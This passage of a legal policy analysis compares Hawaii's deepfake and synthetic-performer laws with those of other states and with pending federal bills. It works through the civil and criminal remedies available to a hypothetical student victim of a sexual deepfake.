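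Hawaii's drafts almost certainly used New York's disclosure law for synthetic performers in advertisements as a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that law on December 11, 2025, seven weeks before House Bill 2137 appeared. Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) lists its penalties as $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Hawaii's drafts set the same amounts, and H.D. 3 made the attorney general responsible for collecting the penalties.

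New York's law, which took effect on June 9, 2026, requires advertisers to disclose a synthetic performer in an advertisement if they actually know the performer is synthetic. The duty applies whether or not the advertisement misleads anyone, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026). Advertisements for films, television programs, video games and other expressive works are exempt, according to the law firm MSK.

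The duty was much narrower in S.D. 2, the last draft to include Part II. That draft would have required disclosure only if the advertiser knew that it was using the performer in a "materially deceptive manner". This meant either presenting the performer as a real person, with a name or life story, who described a personal experience with the product, or falsely claiming that the performer held a specific license, degree or affiliation, such as a medical license.

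New York's law would require a furniture store to label an AI-generated saleswoman in a video. S.D. 2 would have let a store in Hilo leave her unlabeled if she only walked around the showroom and read out prices. It would have required a label if she claimed to be a chiropractor or a customer whose back pain went away after she bought the mattress.

Those advertisements are probably already illegal. A 2024 Federal Trade Commission rule bans testimonials from people who do not exist, and Hawaii's consumer protection law covers deceptive business practices generally. S.D. 2 would have made the violation easier to identify, but its fines were lower than those already available. A rule like New York's would have added more, because it requires disclosure to viewers that a performer is artificial even when the advertisement is otherwise honest.

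The drafting had also become so muddled that a court would have struggled to work out what one exemption covered. New York's exemption for expressive works covers advertisements that promote a film or game. The matching clause in S.D. 2 exempted any "medium used for the publication or dissemination of third-party content" and listed motion pictures and video games as examples. Someone had apparently merged it with the separate exemption for newspapers and television stations.

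The conference committee deleted Part II on April 29. It listed the deletion in its report but gave no reason (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026). The ruling against Hawaii's election law did not require the deletion, because that case concerned political speech, not advertising. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) that a state can require businesses to include factual, uncontroversial information in their advertising.

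Hawaii would have been the second state with such a rule. When New York's law took effect, no other state had one, though a similar bill was pending in California, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Some Hawaii businesses must follow New York's rule anyway. Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* explained that it applies to advertisements that reach consumers in New York, wherever the advertiser is based. A Waikiki resort that advertises to New Yorkers with a computer-generated hula dancer therefore has to disclose that the dancer is synthetic.

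Neither version did much for human performers who lose work to synthetic ones. According to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*, New York's law does not expressly let anyone sue over a missing label, which leaves enforcement to the state. An advertiser that adds the label can still replace any number of actors with synthetic performers.

### What the NO FAKES bill would do

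The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) bill would create a federal property right in a person's voice and visual likeness. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the sponsors' text, would cover computer-generated replicas of anyone, famous or not, including still images. People would be liable for releasing a replica to the public if they knew it was unauthorized or willfully avoided finding out. The plaintiff would not have to prove that the replica was used in an advertisement or caused harm.

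An individual who violates the right would owe at least $5,000 for each work containing the replica, and a company at least $25,000. If the plaintiff's losses plus the defendant's profits exceeded that minimum, the defendant would owe that total instead. The bill would also cover products designed mainly to imitate a specific person without permission, much as Tennessee's law does.

The bill would remove much of the protection platforms have under Act 247. After a valid notice, a service such as YouTube would have to remove the replica and any identical copies users upload later. A service that made no good-faith effort to follow the rules could owe up to $750,000 per work. The bill also classifies itself as an intellectual property law under Section 230, so platforms could not use that section as a defense. Because the right would be federal, the intellectual property exception would cover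 it even under the Ninth Circuit's narrow reading.

In 2026, the sponsors added a procedure for contesting removals. Donaldson (2026) explained in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, written for the law firm Holland & Knight, that the platform would restore the material if a user objects and the person who complained does not sue within 14 days. The objection would need a signature witnessed in person by a notary, along with the user's name, address and consent to be sued. These requirements might deter an anonymous satirist from contesting the removal of a lifelike video of a governor.

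The right would last for ten years after death, and heirs who kept using it commercially could renew it five years at a time for up to 70 years. Although Kamakawiwoʻole died long ago, his heirs could also qualify if they registered within 90 days of the law's effective date and showed recent authorized use of his voice or likeness.

### Why the entertainment industry preferred it

In a joint letter in March 2026, the Motion Picture Association, the Recording Industry Association of America and SAG-AFTRA asked a Hawaii House committee to pause House Bill 2137 while Congress considered the NO FAKES bill. If the legislature would not wait, they wanted to help it adapt the federal bill for Hawaii. SAG-AFTRA's Hawaii local had argued for the state bill a month earlier.

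The three groups wrote that they had negotiated for several years over how to stop abusive replicas without restricting legitimate filmmaking. YouTube, OpenAI, IBM and the National Association of Broadcasters had accepted the resulting compromise. The groups objected that Hawaii's bill departed from it in the definition of an imitation, the prohibited acts, the labeling duty and the exemptions. They also wanted one national standard, since a film or song usually appears in every state at once.

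Each group stood to gain something different from the federal text. Studios would get an exemption for biographical films, which H.D. 2 lacked at the time. A record company could sue over a clone of a singer under exclusive contract to it, as it can in Tennessee. Performers would get limits on how long a license could last, and the union could negotiate different terms in its own agreements.

The Hawaii Senate later adopted much of the studios' wording. Hawaii borrowed the federal bill's limits on what people can sue over but left out its minimum damages, licensing rules and removal procedure, which would have helped record companies and performers most.

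### The bill's progress in Congress

The current version of the NO FAKES Act, S. 4591 in the Senate and H.R. 8915 in the House, dates from May 20, 2026. It is the fourth public version in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, though some members worried about its effect on "legitimate first amendment speech", as Donaldson reported. The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since June 24, and its 16 sponsors include Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

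According to Raw Story, the September 30 objection by Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was part of a long-running dispute with the bill's sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, over how to regulate AI. One senator's objection blocks passage by unanimous consent, but the bill stays on the calendar and its supporters can still seek an ordinary vote. The bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

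### Whether federal law would displace Act 247

If NO FAKES became law as written, it would displace part of Act 247. It would override state claims about digital replicas only "in an expressive work", and it would spare claims that existed on January 2, 2025. The bill's sponsors describe it more broadly, as preempting "future state laws regulating digital replicas", in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

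That date falls one day after the Illinois amendments and California's law on replicas of the dead took effect, so the drafters may have chosen it to protect those laws. Tennessee's law is also protected, but Act 247 is not, because it came a year and a half after the cutoff.

The effect on Hawaii would depend mainly on what counts as an expressive work, a term the bill does not define. A song or an audiobook in a cloned voice surely qualifies, so the voice actor would lose her claim under Act 247. The federal law would largely make up for that loss by entitling her to at least $25,000 from the publishing company. An ordinary commercial probably does not qualify, so the musician could still sue the car dealer under Act 247.

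The widower's video is harder to classify. It resembles an expressive work because it is a short invented scene, but the stranger presented it as real. If a court held that federal law displaced his Hawaii claim, he could sue under the federal law for at least $5,000 without proving distress.

The bill would also leave in place state laws "specifically regulating" sexually explicit or election-related replicas. That exception probably would not cover Act 247, because the act regulates imitations in general. Defamation claims should survive, since they protect a person's reputation rather than a right in a voice or face.

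A broader federal law against state AI regulation could do more damage. Cruz championed a moratorium on such regulation in a budget bill, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove it. Proposals of this kind often exempt laws that apply equally to all technologies. Chapter 482P would fit that exemption, but Act 247 might not, because it covers only imitations made with AI. Dropping "computer-synthesized" fakes from the bill could therefore make the act more vulnerable to being overridden by federal law, a risk nobody mentioned at the time.

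On December 11, 2025, the day Hochul signed New York's advertising law, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for draft legislation to override many of them. In *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images*, Hilfer (2026) warned advertisers that the order made the future of New York's rules unclear.

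An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Act 247 stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. The task force also seems unlikely to target it, because it places no duties on AI developers and no longer requires labels. The White House has also supported federal protection against unauthorized replicas, according to the RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026).

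## How other states compensate victims of sexual deepfakes

Some of House Bill 2137's strongest supporters wanted it to help victims of sexual deepfakes, but Act 247 is poorly suited to those cases. Imua Alliance told senators in an April letter that survivors increasingly reported this kind of abuse "even when no original images exist". The letter is in a packet from the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General. In the same packet, the Commission on the Status of Women wrote that digital exploitation disproportionately affects women and girls.

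A sexual deepfake is often a single still picture, which Act 247 probably does not cover. The abuser may send it to a few people without releasing it to the public, or only threaten to send it. Even a victim with a valid claim probably cannot get any of the $25,000 unless the fake was part of an advertisement. California, Minnesota and Colorado have separate civil claims for sexual fakes that avoid most of these problems. Hawaii also enacted a civil claim for intimate images a week before Act 247, but it may not help people shown in scenes that never happened.

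Suppose a sixteen-year-old girl at a Maui high school has a public Instagram account. A classmate copies a photo from it, uses an AI app to put her face on a nude body, and posts the still image to a chat of thirty students. Her counseling costs $3,000, and a jury would value her distress at $20,000.

### Hawaii's criminal laws

The classmate may have committed a crime before he showed the picture to anyone. Since 2021, the Hawaii Legislature's *Violation of privacy in the first degree* (section 711-1110.9 of the state code) has made it a crime to create, disclose or threaten to disclose certain sexual fakes. The image must show a "composite fictitious person" who is nude or engaged in sexual conduct, with enough of a real person's features that it appears to depict that person. The offense is a class C felony, punishable by up to five years in prison.

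This statute covers still pictures, private messages and threats, so it is much broader than Act 247. But prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted out of revenge or intended to substantially harm the person's health, education, reputation or other listed interests. The classmate might say that he only wanted to make his friends laugh. Because he is sixteen, a family court would ordinarily handle the case.

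A conviction would not compensate the student for her distress. The statute lets a judge order the image destroyed but does not create a civil claim. A court could order restitution under other Hawaii law, but restitution is meant for verified losses such as her counseling bills.

On July 7, 2026, Governor Green signed Act 196, the Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Privacy* (2026), which created a second felony. The offense expressly covers computer-generated intimate images and is a class B felony, punishable by up to ten years in prison. It applies when someone discloses or threatens to disclose an image to coerce the person shown, for example into sending money or more images. It also applies when an adult does this to a minor or a vulnerable adult, when the person shown suffers bodily injury, or when disclosing the image causes that person's death.

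An eighteen-year-old senior who posted the student's picture could therefore face the more serious charge without proof that he meant to harm her. A sixteen-year-old classmate who posted it could face that charge only if he was trying to coerce her or she suffered bodily injury.

### House Bill 1682

Green signed House Bill 1682 on the same day as Act 196. The bill became Act 195, the Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to the Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2026), and took effect immediately. It lets people who suffer harm sue over the disclosure, or threatened disclosure, of a "private intimate image".

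Hawaii's bill began as a copy of a model law from the Uniform Law Commission, a nonprofit that drafts legislation for states to adopt. Ten jurisdictions had enacted the model by February 2026, according to *Written Testimony of Blake Oshiro* (2026).

Act 195 defines an intimate image to include a "computer-generated image or video" of someone undressed, nude or engaged in sexual conduct. The student's picture should meet that definition. The image must also be "private", meaning that someone created or obtained it in circumstances where she reasonably expected privacy, or that someone accessed it through theft, hacking or similar wrongdoing. This requirement is harder to meet because the classmate used a public photograph of her face and the nude scene never took place.

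Civil Beat's *HB 1682* (2026) reproduces the drafts, which show how this mismatch arose. The House version covered only digital images, photographs and videos. The Senate added computer-generated images and "digital replicas" in S.D. 1, and the second term expressly included fake still images.

The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General objected on April 7 that it was unclear how a privacy-based test would apply to wholly invented events. In the same packet, Jane Sternecky of the Uniform Law Commission wrote that the model law was designed for true depictions, and recommended a separate bill on deepfakes. She thought that bill should focus on creating deepfakes. House Bill 2137, a separate deepfake bill already before the Senate, had dropped its ban on creating imitations in February.

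The conference committee deleted "digital replicas" from House Bill 1682 but left in "computer-generated image or video", according to the Hawaii Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 31-26* (2026). The bill's final draft, dated April 29, therefore lost its express coverage of fake still images. The final draft of House Bill 2137 has the same date, and its definition covers only sound recordings and audiovisual works.

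The classmate would argue that the deletion shows Act 195 does not cover deepfakes. The student would reply that the committee kept "computer-generated" for a reason. But those words would have a use even if the classmate is right. If someone stole a real nude photograph and used AI to turn it into a video, the video would be computer-generated and would come from something private.

She could also cite a rule that people who do not consent to the "uncovering" of their bodies keep their expectation of privacy even in public places. But that rule seems aimed at secret photographs taken under clothing, and nobody uncovered the student, so her claim is doubtful. It would be stronger if the classmate had broken into a locked account to get her photograph, though he could still argue that only the original picture was private.

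If Act 195 does apply, it is better for her than Act 247 in most respects. Showing the image to one other person is enough, so she would not have to argue about whether a school chat is public. She would receive the greater of her actual damages or statutory damages of up to $10,000 from each defendant, which in her case is $23,000, without having to make the choice that Act 247 requires. She could also recover the cost of getting copies removed, any money the classmate made, and possibly punitive damages and attorneys' fees.

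The judge would have to order the classmate to delete his copies and identify everyone he sent the picture to. The court could keep her name out of public filings. She could sue until she turned fifty, and possibly later if she discovered a psychological injury as an adult.

### Civil claims in four other states

California's law on sexual deepfakes is section 1708.86 of its Civil Code, which the state expanded through AB 621, *Deepfake pornography* (2025). New York has allowed a similar claim under section 52-c of its Civil Rights Law since 2021. Minnesota enacted its law, *Cause of Action for Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake* (2025), in 2023. Colorado's law, *Intimate Digital Depictions Criminal & Civil Actions*, dates from June 2025.

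| | Hawaii (Act 247) | Hawaii (Act 195) | California | Minnesota | New York | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | Probably not | Yes, if "private" | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Is creation alone enough? | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Is a label a defense? | Unclear | No rule | No | Unclear | No | Could support a parody defense |
| Toolmakers and sites | No toolmaker rule; carriers exempt | No special rule | Liable if they knowingly help | Liable under a separate 2026 law, now on hold | No special rule | Victims cannot sue toolmakers |
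| Suing anonymously | With the court's permission | Court may conceal the name | With the court's permission | Court must allow confidential filings | With the court's permission | Plaintiff may use a pseudonym |
| Money without proof of the exact loss | Up to $25,000 per advertisement | Up to $10,000 per defendant | Up to $50,000, or $250,000 with malice | Up to $100,000, added to actual damages | None fixed | $150,000 |

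Section 230 may still protect a site that only hosts an image someone else made.

California's old statute had the same problem with still pictures that Hawaii's has now, because it applied only to part of an "audiovisual work". AB 621 changed this to "a visual or audiovisual work", according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom approved the change in October 2025, six months before the Hawaii Senate put the narrower wording into House Bill 2137. The New York law that lets victims sue still refers to an audiovisual work, so it may not cover a single fake photograph. The state's criminal law on intimate images has covered digitally altered stills since 2023.

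None of these civil claims allows a suit against someone who makes a fake and shows it to nobody. Megan Hurley said that a man she had considered a dear friend had made fake sexual images of her and dozens of other women, according to CBS News' *Minnesota Gov. Walz signs first-of-its-kind law*. Under Minnesota's 2023 law, such women could sue only if the man spread the images. Oddly, making a sexual fake with intent to harm someone can be a felony in Hawaii without giving that person a right to sue under Act 247 or Act 195.

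The states also differ on whether a disclaimer is a defense. California and New York expressly reject it, which makes sense for sexual images because thirty people would still have seen the student apparently naked even if the classmate had stamped "AI" across the picture.

Minnesota's 2023 law has the same "reasonable person" test as the state's election law, so a defendant could cite the Eighth Circuit's decision on Christopher Kohls's labeled parodies. But the victim would have a good argument that a label alone doesn't put an image outside the law. The 2023 law excuses some clearly labeled fakes that serve a public interest, research or education, but only if the person sharing them also acts in good faith to limit their spread. Those conditions would be pointless if a label were enough.

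A lawsuit can draw new attention to the picture, so a victim may want to sue anonymously. Minnesota requires courts to allow confidential filings, and Colorado lets plaintiffs use pseudonyms, according to BillTrack50. Act 247 has no such rule, so a victim in Hawaii would have to persuade a judge that her privacy outweighs the public's interest in open court records.

The sums plaintiffs can recover differ even more. A California plaintiff can switch from actual to statutory damages at any time before final judgment, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. AB 621 raised maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $50,000, or from $150,000 to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice (Daily Journal's *Assembly Bill 621*). A Colorado plaintiff can choose actual damages or a fixed $150,000, and also receives any money the defendant made from the deepfake. Minnesota's $100,000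 civil penalty goes to the plaintiff on top of her damages. A judge there can also fine a defendant up to $1,000 for each day he disobeys an order.

The drawback of large fixed sums is that a sixteen-year-old who forwards one picture could owe the same $150,000 in Colorado as a man who sells hundreds. Act 195 handles this better because the court must consider the parties' ages, the number of disclosures and how widely the image spread. But its $10,000 limit is low for repeated abuse, since it covers everything one defendant did.

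### Suing the companies behind the tools

AB 621 lets victims sue people who knowingly help others create and share sexual deepfakes. It also applies to companies that keep providing hosting or other services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving notice and evidence of what the site does.

Colorado does not let victims sue the provider of the technology. State Senator Marc Snyder said AI companies had helped draft the bill, according to KRDO, a Colorado Springs television station.

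Minnesota went furthest with its *Prohibition on Nudification Technology*, which took effect on August 1, 2026. It bars anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" pictures of identifiable people by adding realistic intimate body parts that the original did not show. Victims can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and must spend that money on services for crime victims.

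The law exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill, which should protect conventional photo editors. A general-purpose chatbot that edits pictures on request is not covered by this exemption. The statute does not expressly require the developer to know what a user was doing, so a developer that tried to block nude images could still be sued if someone got around the block.

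xAI, the maker of Grok, sued on July 27, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment. A federal judge refused to block the law on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge did not decide how strong the constitutional argument was. An appeals court then temporarily blocked the law (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). As of early December, there was no public report of a later ruling.

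The case does not affect Minnesota's 2023 law, which still lets a victim sue the person who spread the image. That law is easier to defend than a ban on tools because it applies only to someone who spread a fake knowing that the person shown had not consented.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act helps victims in all states get images removed, but it does not let them sue. The act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of identifiable people online without their consent. This includes "digital forgeries" that a reasonable person could not tell from real images.

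For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended to cause harm or caused it, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. For a fake of a minor, they must show that the defendant intended to humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually, and the maximum is three years. The act also covers threats. A court must order a convicted defendant to pay restitution, so some victims may recover their losses without suing.

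The duty to remove images began a year later, on May 19, 2026, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law (New State AI Deepfake Law)*. Platforms that mainly host users' content must provide a way to report these images. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The request, which a parent could send for the student, must be signed, identify the image and state that the person shown did not consent.

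This is a much faster remedy than a court order, and it applies to still pictures, but it may not apply to the school chat. The act excludes email and covers services open to the public, and it is unclear how far that includes private messages. If students repost the picture on their Instagram pages, the duty clearly applies.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty and can seek civil penalties from a platform that ignores it. A victim can complain to the FTC but cannot sue the platform under the act. Critics worry that platforms will wrongly remove lawful pictures, because the act protects them from liability if they do so in good faith. The act also has no procedure for the person who posted a picture to object to its removal.

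### The DEFIANCE Act and other federal claims

Since 2022, federal law has let people sue over the disclosure of real intimate images for $150,000 or their actual losses, but it is doubtful whether that law covers fakes. A federal bill, the Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits (DEFIANCE) Act, would expressly cover them. A victim could recover $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

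Unlike the state claims, the federal bill would also cover people who make a sexual fake intending to disclose it, even if they never do. Plaintiffs could ask to use a pseudonym. The Senate passed the bill without objection in January 2026, but the House must still approve it and the president must sign it. Like the NO FAKES bill, it will lapse if it has not passed by the end of this Congress.

The student might have another federal claim because she is a minor. Federal child pornography law covers pictures altered to show an identifiable child in sexually explicit conduct, and victims can sue for $150,000. But a nude picture does not always qualify, because the law requires sexual conduct or a "lascivious exhibition" of certain parts of the body.

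### The student's picture in three states

The table compares the claims the student would have against her classmate in each state if all the events had happened there. It leaves out punitive damages and attorneys' fees.

| Law | Does it cover the picture? | Most she could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, Act 247 | Probably not, because it is a still image and the chat may not be public | $23,000 |
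| Hawaii, Act 195 | Doubtful, because it may not be "private" | $23,000 |
| Minnesota | Probably | $123,000 |
| California | Probably, but he could dispute whether the chat was public | $50,000, or $250,000 with malice |

In Hawaii, the student's lawyer should plead both statutes and add claims for false light and intentional infliction of emotional distress, neither of which requires a video. If the classmate had made a ten-second clip and posted it on a public page, Act 247 would clearly apply, but the student would still probably be limited to her actual damages.

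Minnesota's law fits her case best. It lists photographs and covers "artificially generated intimate parts" presented as a real person's. Sending a picture to thirty people is dissemination in the ordinary sense, though the classmate might point out that one clause refers to "public dissemination". If Minnesota's ban on nudification tools came back into force, she could also seek up to $69,000 from the company behind the app.

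California's law has covered the still picture since January 2026, but it defines "disclose" as to "publish, make available, or distribute to the public". The victim would argue that "to the public" applies only to "distribute", and that the classmate made the picture available to everyone in the chat. Act 247's drafting history makes the same argument weaker in Hawaii.

The largest award may not bring her the most money, because few sixteen-year-olds could pay it. Minnesota generally limits parents' liability for a child's willful wrongdoing to $1,000. In California, parents' liability for personal injuries covers only medical costs, up to a cap. Hawaii sets no such limit, so if she proved any of her claims there, even an older one such as false light, she could seek the full $23,000 from the classmate's parents.
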